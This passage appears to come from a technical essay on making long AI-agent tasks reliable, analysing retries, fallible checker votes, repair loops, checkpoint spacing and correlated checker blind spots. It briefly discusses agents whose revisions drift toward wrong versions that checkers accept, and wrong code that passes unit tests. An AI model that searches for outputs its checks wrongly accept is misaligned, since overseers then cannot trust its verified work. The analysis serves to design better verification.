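*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the effect of retries on real code. Models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama attempted HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, generating new solutions until one passed the benchmark's ordinary unit tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which of the passing solutions were wrong. The share of wrong solutions among passing solutions rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems quickly and the hard ones remained.

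Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed. Such solutions limit the accuracy that retrying can reach to 1 − q, in the notation above. If a weak model's accepted work is correct less often than a single attempt by a strong model, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution one point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and gave zero if none passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The exact limits are less certain than the mechanism because the models are now old, people wrote the tests, and for some models, including Code Llama, the error rate rose much more slowly for reasons the researchers could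 not identify.

Later work treats the checker's quality as a separate variable. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues on how a checker's trade-off between false accepts and false rejects limits the accuracy achievable with a given amount of computation. It adds that accuracy also depends on how well the generator covers the correct answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs, to separate the effect of better candidates from that of better selection. If p is 0.7 and such checkers never reject good work, q is 24% for the weakest checker and 10% for the strongest, however many times the agent retries.

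### When the attempts run out

Some segments may be impossible, for instance because the specification contradicts itself. Then p is zero, every acceptance is a mistake, and with unlimited retries the gate will eventually accept a bad version. Within ten attempts, a gate with five of the 20%-error checkers does so 45% of the time, and a gate with 15 does so 4% of the time.

So the number of attempts needs a limit, and the system needs a rule for what to do at the limit. Keeping the last attempt is a poor rule. By a formula in Zhao and colleagues, a limit of M attempts with this rule leaves a segment bad with probability

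q[1 − (1 − s)ᴹ] + (1 − s)ᴹ⁻¹(1 − p)(1 − A).

The second term is the chance that the gate rejects every attempt and the last one is bad. With p = 0.7, 15 checks and a limit of three attempts, 2.9% of segments end up bad, compared with 0.18% without a limit. The 2.9% rate is slightly worse than the rate for only five checks with no limit on attempts.

When a segment reaches the retry limit, the agent should stop or hand the segment to a person. If every segment has p = 0.7, about three segments in a 100-segment task reach a limit of three attempts. With a limit of ten, this happens in only one task in 1,600. If a third of the segments are hard, with p = 0.2, about 10% of the hard ones still reach the limit of ten, and a person has to step in about three times per task.

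Repeated rejections can also mean that an earlier module is bad. In the migration, about 0.3% of the modules that pass a majority of five checks are bad. Suppose a bad module makes every conversion of the next one fail. The gate then rejects the next module 94% of the time, compared with 5.5% after a sound module. Two rejections in a row raise the probability that the earlier module is bad from 0.3% to 47%, and a third raises it to 94%. These probabilities are too high if the rejected module is known to be difficult, because difficulty alone would also cause repeated rejections. Still, after two or three rejections it is sensible to re-examine the checkpoint before returning to it again.

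*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that rolling a virtual machine back to a snapshot is slow and takes up storage, and that replaying the agent's actions can introduce new errors. It therefore lets checkers read but not change anything, so that several can inspect the same machine in turn without a reset. A gate with many checks would benefit from the same restriction.

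### Repair instead of a fresh attempt

A repair starts from the rejected version. It can preserve the parts that were right, but it can also damage them. Let g be the probability that a repair fixes a bad segment and h the probability that it breaks a good one. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models an agent that repairs each rejected segment and then moves on. The segment ends up good with probability

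p′ = p(1 − Rh) + (1 − p)(1 − A)g,

so the loop helps only if

(1 − p)(1 − A)g > pRh.

The left side is the share of segments that were bad and that the loop catches and fixes. The right side is the share that were good and that it rejects and breaks.

This condition can be hard to meet when the agent is already good. With a single check per module in the migration, 70% of the rejected modules are good, so a repair must be at least 2.4 times as likely to fix a bad module as to break a good one. With a majority of five checks, only 15% of the rejected modules are good, and repair helps as long as its chance of fixing a bad module is more than about a sixth of its chance of breaking a good one.

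A fresh attempt fits the same formula, with g = p and h = 1 − p. The condition then reduces to 1 − R > A, which holds for any gate that accepts good work more often than bad. With such a gate, if p is the same for every segment, replacing rejected work with a fresh attempt always raises the chance of success, while a repair can lower it. Repair is better when the agent is more likely to fix the module than to write a correct one from scratch, or when a new attempt costs too much.

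Dastidar, who founded and runs Leni, tested the company's AI business analyst on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each workbook, a separate program recalculated the formulas, and a small trained model compared the results with the instructions. This check ran on 397 tasks and flagged eight workbooks. All eight contained errors, and the agent repaired six. The check passed the other 389 workbooks, 32 of which were faulty.

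The checker's false-accept rate was thus 80%, g was about 0.75, and R was zero, with an upper limit of about 1%. The six repairs accounted for 1.5 of the 11 percentage points by which the score improved over the bare model. Most of the rest came from prompts and other structure around the model. Dastidar observes that the formula reproduces the 1.5 points, but it has to, because the rates come from the same counts.

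These data can't be used to estimate h, because the checker never flagged a correct workbook and so the agent never had a chance to break one in response. For the same reason, the condition for a helpful loop held automatically. The preprint also reports that 26 tasks entered a second round after the agent changed its output, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags.

The data also don't test the prediction that matters most for long tasks, that the loop's benefit grows with the length of the chain. Each task was a separate workbook, and Dastidar calls the prediction untested. If ten such steps ran in sequence and the formula held, the loop would raise the success rate from 35% to 41%, or to 66% if the checker caught 80% of the errors instead of 20%. In a single trial, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two when the model that had edited the workbook also checked it. Nobody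 has independently replicated the evaluation.

### When to stop repairing

Many systems repair the same piece of work several times. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, work out when another round is worthwhile. If b is the current probability that the work is good, one more repair changes it by (1 − b)g − bh. This is positive only as long as

b < g/(g + h).

If b is the chance that a rejected segment is good, this is Dastidar's condition again. The boundary depends only on the repairer, but the checks determine how well the system can estimate b.

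Wu and colleagues measured very different boundaries in experiments with small open models. On school mathematics problems under normal conditions, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42% of wrong solutions and broke 2% of correct ones, which puts the boundary at 0.95. Five rounds of repair raised the share of correct solutions from 74% to 87.5%. In a stress test, the repairer saw a copy of the problem with altered numbers or conditions, while the checker saw the original. The model then fixed 32% of wrong solutions and broke 79% of correct ones, which lowered the boundary to 0.29.

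The table shows the results of the stress test on 500 problems, with eight checks per round.

| Policy | Correct at the end | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until a majority accepts, at most five times | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Wu and colleagues' stopping rule | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |

The collapse in the last row comes from repairing everything, including work that the checks had accepted. A majority gate avoided nearly all of that damage, but its repairs brought no gain. The stopping rule did better than the majority gate, but its lead over no repair could be due to chance. It also beat a version that used the true error rates and scored 69.4%. Part of its advantage probably came from estimation errors that made it repair less often.

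The stopping rule fails when the checker can barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones. With Llama 3 8B as the checker, which accepted 39% of correct solutions and 36% of wrong ones, the rule left only 22% of the solutions correct, compared with 80% without any repair. A simpler rule from the same preprint, which keeps the earlier version unless the repaired one receives at least five more of the eight votes, left 79% correct. It gains less when repairs work well, ending at 81% under normal conditions instead of 87.5%.

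These damage rates are extreme because the problem statements were corrupted, and larger models would probably do less damage. But an agent that repairs an invoice module from an outdated specification is similarly working from faulty instructions. Keeping the old version until the new one has clearly won more votes is an easy way to guard against such damage.

### How long a segment should be

The migration divides naturally into modules, but an agent often works in many small steps, and someone has to decide how many steps make up a segment. Shorter segments take more compute to check, but less work is lost when one is rejected.

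Zhao and colleagues solve this trade-off for a perfect check. Let each step fail independently with probability ε, and let a check cost c times as much as a step. A segment of k steps costs k + c per attempt and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. There are n/k segments, and the expected cost of the whole task is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

With β = −ln(1 − ε), the cheapest segment length is

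k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c),

or roughly √(c/ε) when c and ε are small. If checks cost four times as much, segments should be about twice as long.

This rule closely resembles J. W. Young's rule for how often to save the state of a long computation, but Young's interval is longer by a factor of √2. The difference arises because a failure in Young's setting loses half an interval of work on average, while an error caught by a check at the end of a segment is found only after the agent has finished all k steps.

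The square-root law assumes that every check takes the same amount of compute, however much work it covers. If the compute is instead proportional to the work covered, checking after every step uses the least compute overall. A language model that reads all the changed code probably falls between these two cases, since it reads the same instructions and background each time but more code for a longer segment.

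### The checkpoint law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each task was a chain of 16 arithmetic steps, in which the model multiplied a number by a constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated error rates on one set of chains and fixed their predictions before running the model on new chains. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. They expected 45% of chains to succeed without any checks, and 51 of 100 did.

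A program then checked each segment without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps. At the measured error rate, the formula gives these expected step counts for a chain.

| Steps per segment | Check costs 1 | Check costs 4 | Check costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 53.1 | 159.2 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 71.4 |

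The lowest-cost segment lengths in the experiment were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as predicted, although the formula gives 16 only a slight advantage over 8. For four-step segments at a price of 1, the measured cost was 24.2 (95% interval 22.3 to 26.3). Segments of 16 steps needed 2.08 attempts on average, against a predicted 2.23.

In a second test, the researchers compared several policies on 100 new chains each, with a target of at most 10% failures. They counted each check as 0.874 steps, based on the tokens GPT-6 Astra uses for a yes-or-no verdict. Before the test, their rule selected four-step segments with rollback. Of the policies that met the target, this one used the fewest tokens. It failed on one of 100 chains and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps, exactly as forecast.

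Both tests show that the formula predicts the amount of rework well, but neither tests a gate made of fallible models. A program still gave the verdicts in the second test, and a program that can check this arithmetic could also have done the arithmetic itself. Contrary to the assumption of equal error rates, errors were much more common at some points in a chain than at others, and the model's own verdicts depended on which answer it was judging. A vote among 15 answers at each step got all 96 steps of six chains right, but six chains are too few to say much about long tasks.

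Zhao and colleagues also had the model solve chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It solved all 70 chains when it worked step by step with a model as checker, and 65 when it did the whole chain in one call. An exact test on a five-chain difference gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The two methods also differed in more than the checking, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

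### Segment length with an imperfect gate

With fallible checks, segment length affects reliability as well as cost, but the effect on reliability is surprisingly small if A and R stay the same. Longer segments are more likely to be bad, but there are fewer gates where a bad one can be accepted, and the two effects nearly cancel. For the migration with a majority of five checks at each gate, the accepted-error formula gives the following results.

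| Gate after every | All 20 modules good | Module conversions | Checks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 module | 94% | 21 | 106 |
| 5 modules | 93% | 26 | 26 |
| 10 modules | 93% | 32 | 16 |
| 20 modules | 91% | 51 | 13 |

Checking once every five modules would remove three quarters of the checks and add about four or five conversions. But A probably changes with segment length. A checker may well miss a single rounding error more often in five modules than in one, although a segment with several errors gives it more to find. Anyone using long segments should measure A on segments of that length.

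Quick checks after each step also combine well with an occasional thorough one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent fails at 5% of its 1,020 steps. A quick check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, accepts 1% of bad steps and rejects 5% of good ones, while a perfect check of a whole segment takes as much work as two steps. With only the perfect check, used about every five steps, the total work is 1.81 steps for each step of the task. With only quick checks, the agent needs two per step to keep the chance of failure below 5%, and the total is 1.63. With one quick check per step and a perfect one every 51 steps, the total falls to 1.41 and no errors remain at the end. For the migration, the thorough check might be a full comparison of old and new invoices after every few modules, though it would have to be close to perfect for these savings to hold.

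## How the number of checks grows with task length

With seven checks per module, the 20-module migration has a better than 95% chance of success. With the same agent and checkers, a 2,000-module migration needs 25 checks per module to reach the same chance. The number of checks per module grows with the logarithm of the task length, so the total number of checks grows only a little faster than the task length.

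### From the whole task to one gate

Suppose a task may fail with probability at most δ. It fails if any accepted segment is bad, and the chance of at least one bad segment among n cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, nq. So it is enough if

q ≤ δ/n.

This step holds even if errors in different segments tend to occur together. By the formula for accepted work, q is at most (1 − p)A / [p(1 − R)], so a gate is good enough if

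A ≤ (δ/n) × p(1 − R)/(1 − p).

The last factor depends on the agent and barely changes with n. In the migration it is about 19. For a majority vote, A is at most (4a(1 − a))^(m/2), and taking logarithms gives a sufficient number of checks:

m ≥ 2 ln[ n(1 − p) / (δp(1 − R)) ] / ln[ 1/(4a(1 − a)) ].

The task length n appears only inside the logarithm, so each gate needs on the order of log(n/δ) checks, and the whole task needs on the order of n log(n/δ). Retries multiply the total by a constant, about 1.05 in the migration.

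With a = 0.2 the denominator is 0.446, so a task ten times as long needs about ten more checks per gate (2 × 2.30/0.446). Making δ ten times smaller has the same effect, because only the ratio n/δ matters. Converting the 20 modules with 99.5% reliability instead of 95% takes 15 checks at the gate instead of seven.

The formula is a bound and overestimates m, so the table uses exact binomial sums. The agent and checkers are the same as in the migration (p = 0.95, a = 0.20, r = 0.10), and the target is 95%.

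| Segments n | Largest allowed A | Checks per gate m | Checks in total, retries included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 5 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 13 | 1,370 |
| 1,000 | 0.00097 | 21 | 22,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000097 | 51 | 53.7 million |

Each tenfold increase in segments adds ten checks from 1,000 segments upwards, but only eight below that, because the exact tail falls faster than the bound when m is small. The bound would give 33 checks instead of 21 for 1,000 segments, and 63 instead of 51 for a million.

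The law also gives the longest task that a fixed gate supports, about δp / [(1 − p)A] segments. This length grows exponentially with m. Seven checks support 29 modules, 15 support 229, 21 support about 1,000, and 51 support 1.2 million. Each extra pair of checks makes the longest possible task about 1.6 times as long.

### Why weak checkers cost so much

The logarithm grows slowly with task length, but the multiplier in front of it depends on a and grows without limit as a approaches 1/2. The next table changes only the false-accept rate of a single check.

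| a | Checks per gate, 1,000 segments | Checks per gate, 1,000,000 segments | Extra checks for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 23 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 55 | 131 | 26 |
| 0.40 | 235 | 555 | 113 |
| 0.45 | 955 | 2,253 | 458 |

If each check errs 49% of the time (a = 0.49), a task of 1,000 segments would need about 24,000 checks per gate. For checks that err at most a third of the time, Lu's preprint gives the bound exp(−m/18), where m is the number of checks per gate. This implies 41 more checks per gate for each tenfold increase in task length.

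A weak agent increases the number of checks much less than a weak checker does. If the agent gets only half of its first attempts right instead of 95%, a gate with a = 0.2 needs 35 checks instead of 21 for 1,000 segments. The increase stays at about 14 checks for longer tasks, although the agent also needs two attempts per segment. A worse checker, by contrast, multiplies the total number of checks the gate needs.

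*Maestro Order* finds the same pattern for gates that need unanimous acceptance. There, checkers with a ratio (1 − r)/a of 8 need a third as many checks as checkers with a ratio of 2. The preprint concludes that a modest improvement in the checker often helps more than many extra votes. That advice follows from the algebra, and its simulations obey the same algebra, but it seems right to me­

The number of checks needed rises sharply as a approaches 1/2, largely because the gate uses a simple majority. If r is 0.10 and a is 0.45, the gate for 1,000 segments can require 20 acceptances out of 25 checks instead of a majority of 955. It then accepts 0.04% of bad segments and rejects 3% of good ones. If a is 0.20, requiring 13 acceptances out of 16 checks is good enough for a million segments, while a simple majority needs 51 checks. The 16-check gate also rejects fewer good segments than a single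 check does.

These savings reduce the constant multiplier but don't remove the logarithmic factor. All the numbers also depend on the verdicts being conditionally independent. Adding more votes won't catch a flaw that every checker misses, so such flaws limit how long a reliable task can be.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this scaling with votes on answers instead of verifiers' verdicts. Its system, MAKER, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, splits a task into the smallest possible steps and has a language model answer each step several times. MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes, then moves to the next step.

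To analyse the vote, the researchers assume that the right answer, with probability p per sample, competes against a single wrong one. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct result by p/(1 − p). Raising the expression to the power n gives the chance that all n steps are right, and solving for k gives the smallest lead that meets the target:

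k = ⌈ ln((1 − δ)^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) ⌉.

For small δ this is about ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), so it again grows logarithmically with n. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, and the whole task takes on the order of n log n votes. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, which keeps the elapsed time proportional to n.

For a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, the winning answer at each step needs a lead (k) of 3 votes if the model is right 99.9% of the time, 4 at 99%, 8 at 90% and 42 at 60%. At 60%, each step would take about 210 votes.

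Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the standard procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The researchers first measured error rates on random samples of steps and compared the expected costs of different models. They picked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The formula gave k = 3, which is right for any error rate between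 about 0.02% and 0.36%.

The system then solved the whole puzzle without error. It drew at least three samples per step, for a total of more than three million calls. After the third vote, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so later votes added relatively few calls.

MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. The error rate was around 10% for responses over about 700 tokens, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Such long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much. The main benefit of the filter was that it left fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, the run should have had at most one or two such steps, but without the filter it had many more.

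One step needed 18 votes. The model repeatedly misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers. Checkers' wrong verdicts cannot split like this, because every checker that overlooks a mistake votes to accept.

The result shows that a system can execute a known procedure for a very long time. It is much weaker evidence about tasks like the migration. A few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the researchers deliberately put the strategy in the prompt to separate execution from planning. They could easily measure the error rate because they knew the right answer to every step. They did the full run only once, so it doesn't establish how often the system would succeed.

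Voting on answers also depends on small steps, because longer answers rarely match exactly. Under the researchers' cost formula, for a million-step task with 99% accuracy per step, voting on groups of 100 steps costs twice as much as voting on each step separately, and voting on groups of 1,000 costs about 17,000 times as much.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, agents also voted on how to divide the problem. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit products in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards tasks without a given procedure, though multiplication still has one right answer, and the agents' answers are easy to compare.

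### Whether the logarithm is unavoidable

If a gate's decision is final, the number of checks per module must grow at least logarithmically with the number of modules, however the verdicts are combined. The strongest evidence m checks can give for a module is that all of them accept it. In a task with a million modules, each accepted module needs odds of about 19.5 million to one of being correct. By the formula from *Odds Law*, reaching those odds takes at least ten checks, even if all of them accept.

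Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for agents that have no checker and can only sample answers. Their upper bound comes first. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most common wrong one, and let W be the number of possible wrong answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given wrong answer gets at least as many of m votes as the right one with probability at most exp(−mγ²/2). Adding this up over W wrong answers and n steps shows that

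m = (2/γ²) ln(Wn/δ)

votes per step are enough.

The lower bound uses a task in which an agent walks down a binary tree of depth n. At every node, one of the two branches is correct, and each call to the model returns the correct one with probability 1/2 + γ/2. Nodes below a wrong turn look exactly like those on the correct path, and the model's answers there also favor one branch, so nothing later reveals the mistake. The agent can take any number of samples at a node, but it cannot go back after choosing a branch.

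Any such agent that reaches the right leaf with probability at least 1 − δ needs an average of at least

(n/4γ²) ln(n/8δ)

calls in total, for γ up to 1/2 and δ up to 1/4. The proof treats each node as a test between two biased coins. With x samples on average, the chance of choosing the wrong branch is at least ¼ exp(−3γ²x), while the chances of error over all n nodes can add up to no more than 2δ. Because the error falls exponentially with x, moving samples from one node to another raises the total error. The cheapest plan therefore spreads the samples evenly, which leaves each node an error of order δ/n.

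The two bounds have the same order of growth but are far apart. For a 95% chance of completing a 1,000-step task with samples that are right 75% of the time, the lower bound is 7.8 calls per step and the upper bound is 80. An exact calculation for a majority vote gives 53. Stopping as soon as one answer leads by nine votes reduces the average to 18 calls.

With a checker that never errs, the logarithm disappears, and the same model needs 1.33 attempts and 1.33 checks per step whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. Zhao and colleagues attribute the saving to feedback on correctness, which extra samples alone do not provide. Occasional perfect checks have much the same effect. In their example with one thorough check every 51 steps, the quick checks in between only need to be reliable over 51 steps, however long the task is.

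### Going back on later evidence

The lower bound assumes that the agent cannot return to an earlier step and that later steps reveal nothing about earlier mistakes. If the agent can go back and mistakes leave traces in later steps, it can avoid the logarithmic factor in the number of checks, even when the checks are fallible.

Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal showed this for searching in *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994). A binary search finds an item in a sorted list by halving the range at each comparison. If each comparison can be wrong with a fixed probability, repeating every comparison until all of them are probably right adds the logarithmic factor. Their method instead first tests whether the item is in the current range, and goes back to the previous, larger range if the test fails. For a search of depth n, this takes on the order of n + log(1/δ) comparisons instead of n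 log(n/δ). An early mistake does little damage because later tests keep indicating that the item is missing from the range.

An agent could work in a similar way. In every round, a single check would inspect everything built so far. The agent would add a segment if the check accepts and remove the last one if it rejects. With the migration's error rates, a round that starts from sound work goes right with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A round that starts from work containing a bad segment goes right with probability 0.80, which is the probability that the check rejects the work and the agent removes a segment.

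The score is the number of good segments before the first bad one, minus the number of segments from the bad one onward. It rises by one in every round that goes right and falls by at most one in every round that goes wrong, so it rises by at least 0.6 per round on average. When the score reaches n, the first n segments are all good. After the last segment, the agent keeps checking and counts each acceptance as an extra empty segment, so that there is still time to remove a late mistake.

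By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,842 rounds are enough for 1,000 segments with 95% reliability, and 1.67 million are enough for a million. Each round uses one check and at most one conversion. Majority gates need 22,100 checks for the shorter task and 53.7 million for the longer one, although they redo less work.

Leonard Schulman obtained a similar result in the 1990s for two parties conversing over a noisy line, where each message depends on the ones before it. Repeating every bit often enough to make the whole conversation reliable multiplies its length by a logarithmic factor. Schulman instead encoded each message so that it also depended on the sender's entire history. A misunderstanding then becomes easier to detect as the conversation continues, and the parties return to the point where they diverged. The conversation becomes longer only by a constant factor, and the chance of failure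 falls exponentially with its length.

For agents, the hard condition to meet is that a check must still catch an old mistake with a fixed probability after the agent has built a lot on top of it. A noisy search can test its whole path with a couple of comparisons, and Schulman's code builds the evidence into every message. Software partly meets this condition. A rounding error in the invoice module will probably show up later when the refunds do not add up. A mistake in a tax rule that applies to three customers may never show up, and for such errors the logarithmic factor remains. Feige and colleagues found the same limit for computing whether a list of n noisy bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every bit affects the answer and no bit gives information about another, so the task takes on the order of n log(n/δ) queries.

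Backtracking also requires steps that the agent can undo or redo, such as converting a module, so it wouldn't work for sending an invoice. A system could use backtracking and checks that take little compute for reversible work, and save the large votes for actions it can't undo.

### When checks get harder as the task grows

The n log n law assumes that a stays the same however long the task is. This was nearly true in MAKER, where each call saw only the current position, the previous move and the rules, and the measured error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased. In the migration, however, module 1,500 has to agree with many earlier modules, so a checker has more to compare and can miss more.

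Suppose a is 0.20 for a task of ten modules and rises by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in length. The majority gate then needs 19 checks for 100 modules, 55 for 1,000 and 2,253 for a million, compared with 13, 21 and 51 if a stayed at 0.20. If the distance between a and 1/2 instead halves with every tenfold increase, the number of checks per gate roughly quadruples each time, and the total number of checks grows faster than n^1.6. Once a passes 1/2, only a cut-off higher than a majority can work, and if a reaches 1 − r, no cut-off works.

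Each check may also take more work as the task gets longer. If the checker has to read all the earlier work every time, the reading per check grows in proportion to n, and the total grows as n² log n. For a million modules, the extra factor of n would matter far more than the logarithm. Clear interfaces between modules reduce this reading, because a checker can read a short description of the earlier work instead of the work itself.

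Checking only at the end is the extreme case. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) analyses robots that propose complete plans until a verifier accepts one. If the planner makes at most N proposals and the verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most ε, the chance of ending up with an invalid plan is at most Nε. But the share of valid plans can fall exponentially with task length, and N must then rise exponentially unless the planner learns from rejections. If ε stays fixed, the N needed to find a valid plan eventually makes Nε too large for the bound to be useful.

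The bound Nε is a worst case, but the exact formula for accepted work leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the agent converts 100 modules, each with p = 0.95, before a single gate checks the result. Only 0.6% of attempts are entirely good. Even if a remains 0.20 for work this large, a 95% target requires 27 checks at that gate and about 163 complete attempts, or 16,300 module conversions. With a gate after every module, the agent needs 105 conversions. The number of checks at a single final gate grows in proportion to n, and the number of attempts grows exponentially.

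Soh and Lim recommend checking at intermediate points and using the verifier's feedback to steer the next proposal. If each round multiplies the share of valid proposals by a constant factor, the number of rounds needs to grow only in proportion to the task's length. For the guarantee to hold, ε must then shrink in inverse proportion to that length. A majority vote of independent checks can achieve this with a number of votes that grows with the logarithm of the length.

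## What shared errors do to the vote

The binomial formula gives a better than 95% chance of converting 2,000 billing modules correctly with 25 checks per module. If 2% of bad modules fool every checker, the chance falls to about 12%, and adding checks does not raise it. The logarithmic law depends on assumptions about independence, some parts of it much more than others.

### Which independence the results need

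| Assumption | What depends on it | What holds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks err independently on the same segment | the binomial formula, the exponential bounds and the logarithmic growth of m | the formula for q, with the stack's true A and R |
| Error rates are the same for this agent's mistakes as for the mistakes used to measure them | any prediction from rates measured elsewhere | all the formulas, with rates measured on this agent's work |
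| Accepted segments go wrong independently | the success probability (1 − q)ⁿ | a success probability of at least 1 − nq |

However the checks depend on each other, the rate A at which a majority vote accepts bad segments is less than twice the rate a for a single check. On average, ma of the m checks accept a bad segment, and a majority needs at least (m + 1)/2 of them, so A is at most 2ma/(m + 1). For three checks with a = 0.2, A can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It is 0 if no two checks ever accept the same bad segment, 0.2 if all three always agree, and 0.3 if 30% of bad segments are each accepted by exactly two checks and the rest by none. A gate that requires unanimity never accepts more bad segments than its strictest check would alone.

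The second assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, once it is known whether the work is right. The central lemma of *Odds Law* requires this. Suppose a team plants artificial errors in some billing modules, and each checker accepts 5% of them. Three independent checks should then have an A of 0.7%. But if each checker accepts 20% of the agent's own mistakes, A is 10%, and the chance that all 20 modules are good is 89% instead of 99%.

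The false-accept rate can also rise during the job. An agent that revises its work in response to rejections may come across wrong versions that the checkers accept. *Odds Law* therefore replaces the false-accept rate *a* with the highest rate that an agent could reach by searching for such versions. If that rate is as high as the acceptance rate for good work, an acceptance is no evidence that the work is good. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts only valid proofs, however the agent found them.

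Independence between segments matters least, because the union bound, which turns a reliability target for the whole task into one for each gate, holds however the errors cluster. If each of 20 accepted modules is bad with probability 0.0026, the whole migration succeeds with a probability between 94.8% and 99.7%. Independent errors give 94.9%, close to the worst case. The probability reaches 99.7% if all the errors fall in the same few migrations.

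### A shared blind spot

Let c be the probability that a bad segment is of a kind that every checker accepts. If the checks are independent on all other bad segments and accept them at a rate a₀, a majority has

A = c + (1 − c) × B(m, a₀),

where B is the binomial tail from before. More checks shrink only the second term, so A never falls below c. Weighting the votes or raising the cut-off doesn't help either, since any gate that accepts a unanimously approved segment accepts these too.

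In the 100-segment task with p = 0.7 and checkers that err 20% of the time, the chance that all segments are good is 83% with 15 independent checks per segment and 96% with 21. If 2% of bad segments fool every checker, while each checker's overall false-accept rate stays at 20%, the chance drops to 38% with 15 checks and 42% with 21, and no number of checks raises it above 43%.

The reason is that q has a floor as well. With A at 0.02 and R close to zero,

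q = 0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7) = 0.0085.

Twelve such segments are all good with probability 90.3%, and 13 with probability 89.5%. A target of 90% therefore limits the task to 12 segments. For small δ and c, the limit is roughly

n ≈ δp / [(1 − p)c].

A better agent helps much more when verifiers share errors than when their errors are independent. With independent errors, a weak agent only adds a fixed number of checks per gate. With shared errors, raising p from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the limit from 12 segments to 100, and halving c doubles the limit. For the 2,000-module migration to meet its 95% target, the verifiers' shared blind spot can include only about one in every 2,000 bad modules.

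Checkers that use different models can still miss the same mistake. If they all compare the converted code with a specification that gives an old tax rate, none of them can detect the error. *Odds Law* states the general limit that checkers working from the same evidence cannot reach a better decision than the best one possible from that evidence. A later module might still expose the mistake, but only if its checks use new evidence.

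Shared false rejections do less harm at first. If all checkers reject the same 10% of good segments, q rises only from 0.0085 to 0.0094, and the agent redoes more work. They become dangerous when the checkers reject *every* correct version of one module, which an outdated specification could cause. Then, as with an impossible segment, only a wrong version can pass.

### When some errors are harder to catch than others

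Most mistakes probably get past some checkers but not others. Let x be the probability that a randomly chosen checker accepts a particular bad segment. An obvious crash might have x = 0.01 and a subtle rounding error x = 0.7. The single-check rate a is the average of x over all bad segments. Even if the checkers err independently on each segment, their verdicts are correlated over the whole set. When one checker accepts a bad segment, that segment is more likely to be hard to judge correctly, so the next checker is also more likely to accept it.

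A is the binomial tail averaged over the values of x. As m grows, the 
probability that the majority accepts a given segment tends to 0 if x is below 1/2 and to 1 if x is above 1/2. The false-accept rate therefore tends to the share of bad segments that more than half of checkers would accept, plus half the share with x exactly 1/2.

As an example, suppose x follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Parameters of 0.8 and 3.2 give a mean of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2 between two verdicts on the same bad segment. About 23% of bad segments then have x below 0.05, and 8.0% have x above 0.5. The table compares A under this model and the earlier ones. A single check has a = 0.2 in every column.

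| Checks m | Independent | 2% shared blind spot | Beta, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.099 |
| 51 | 0.0000008 | 0.020 | 0.086 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

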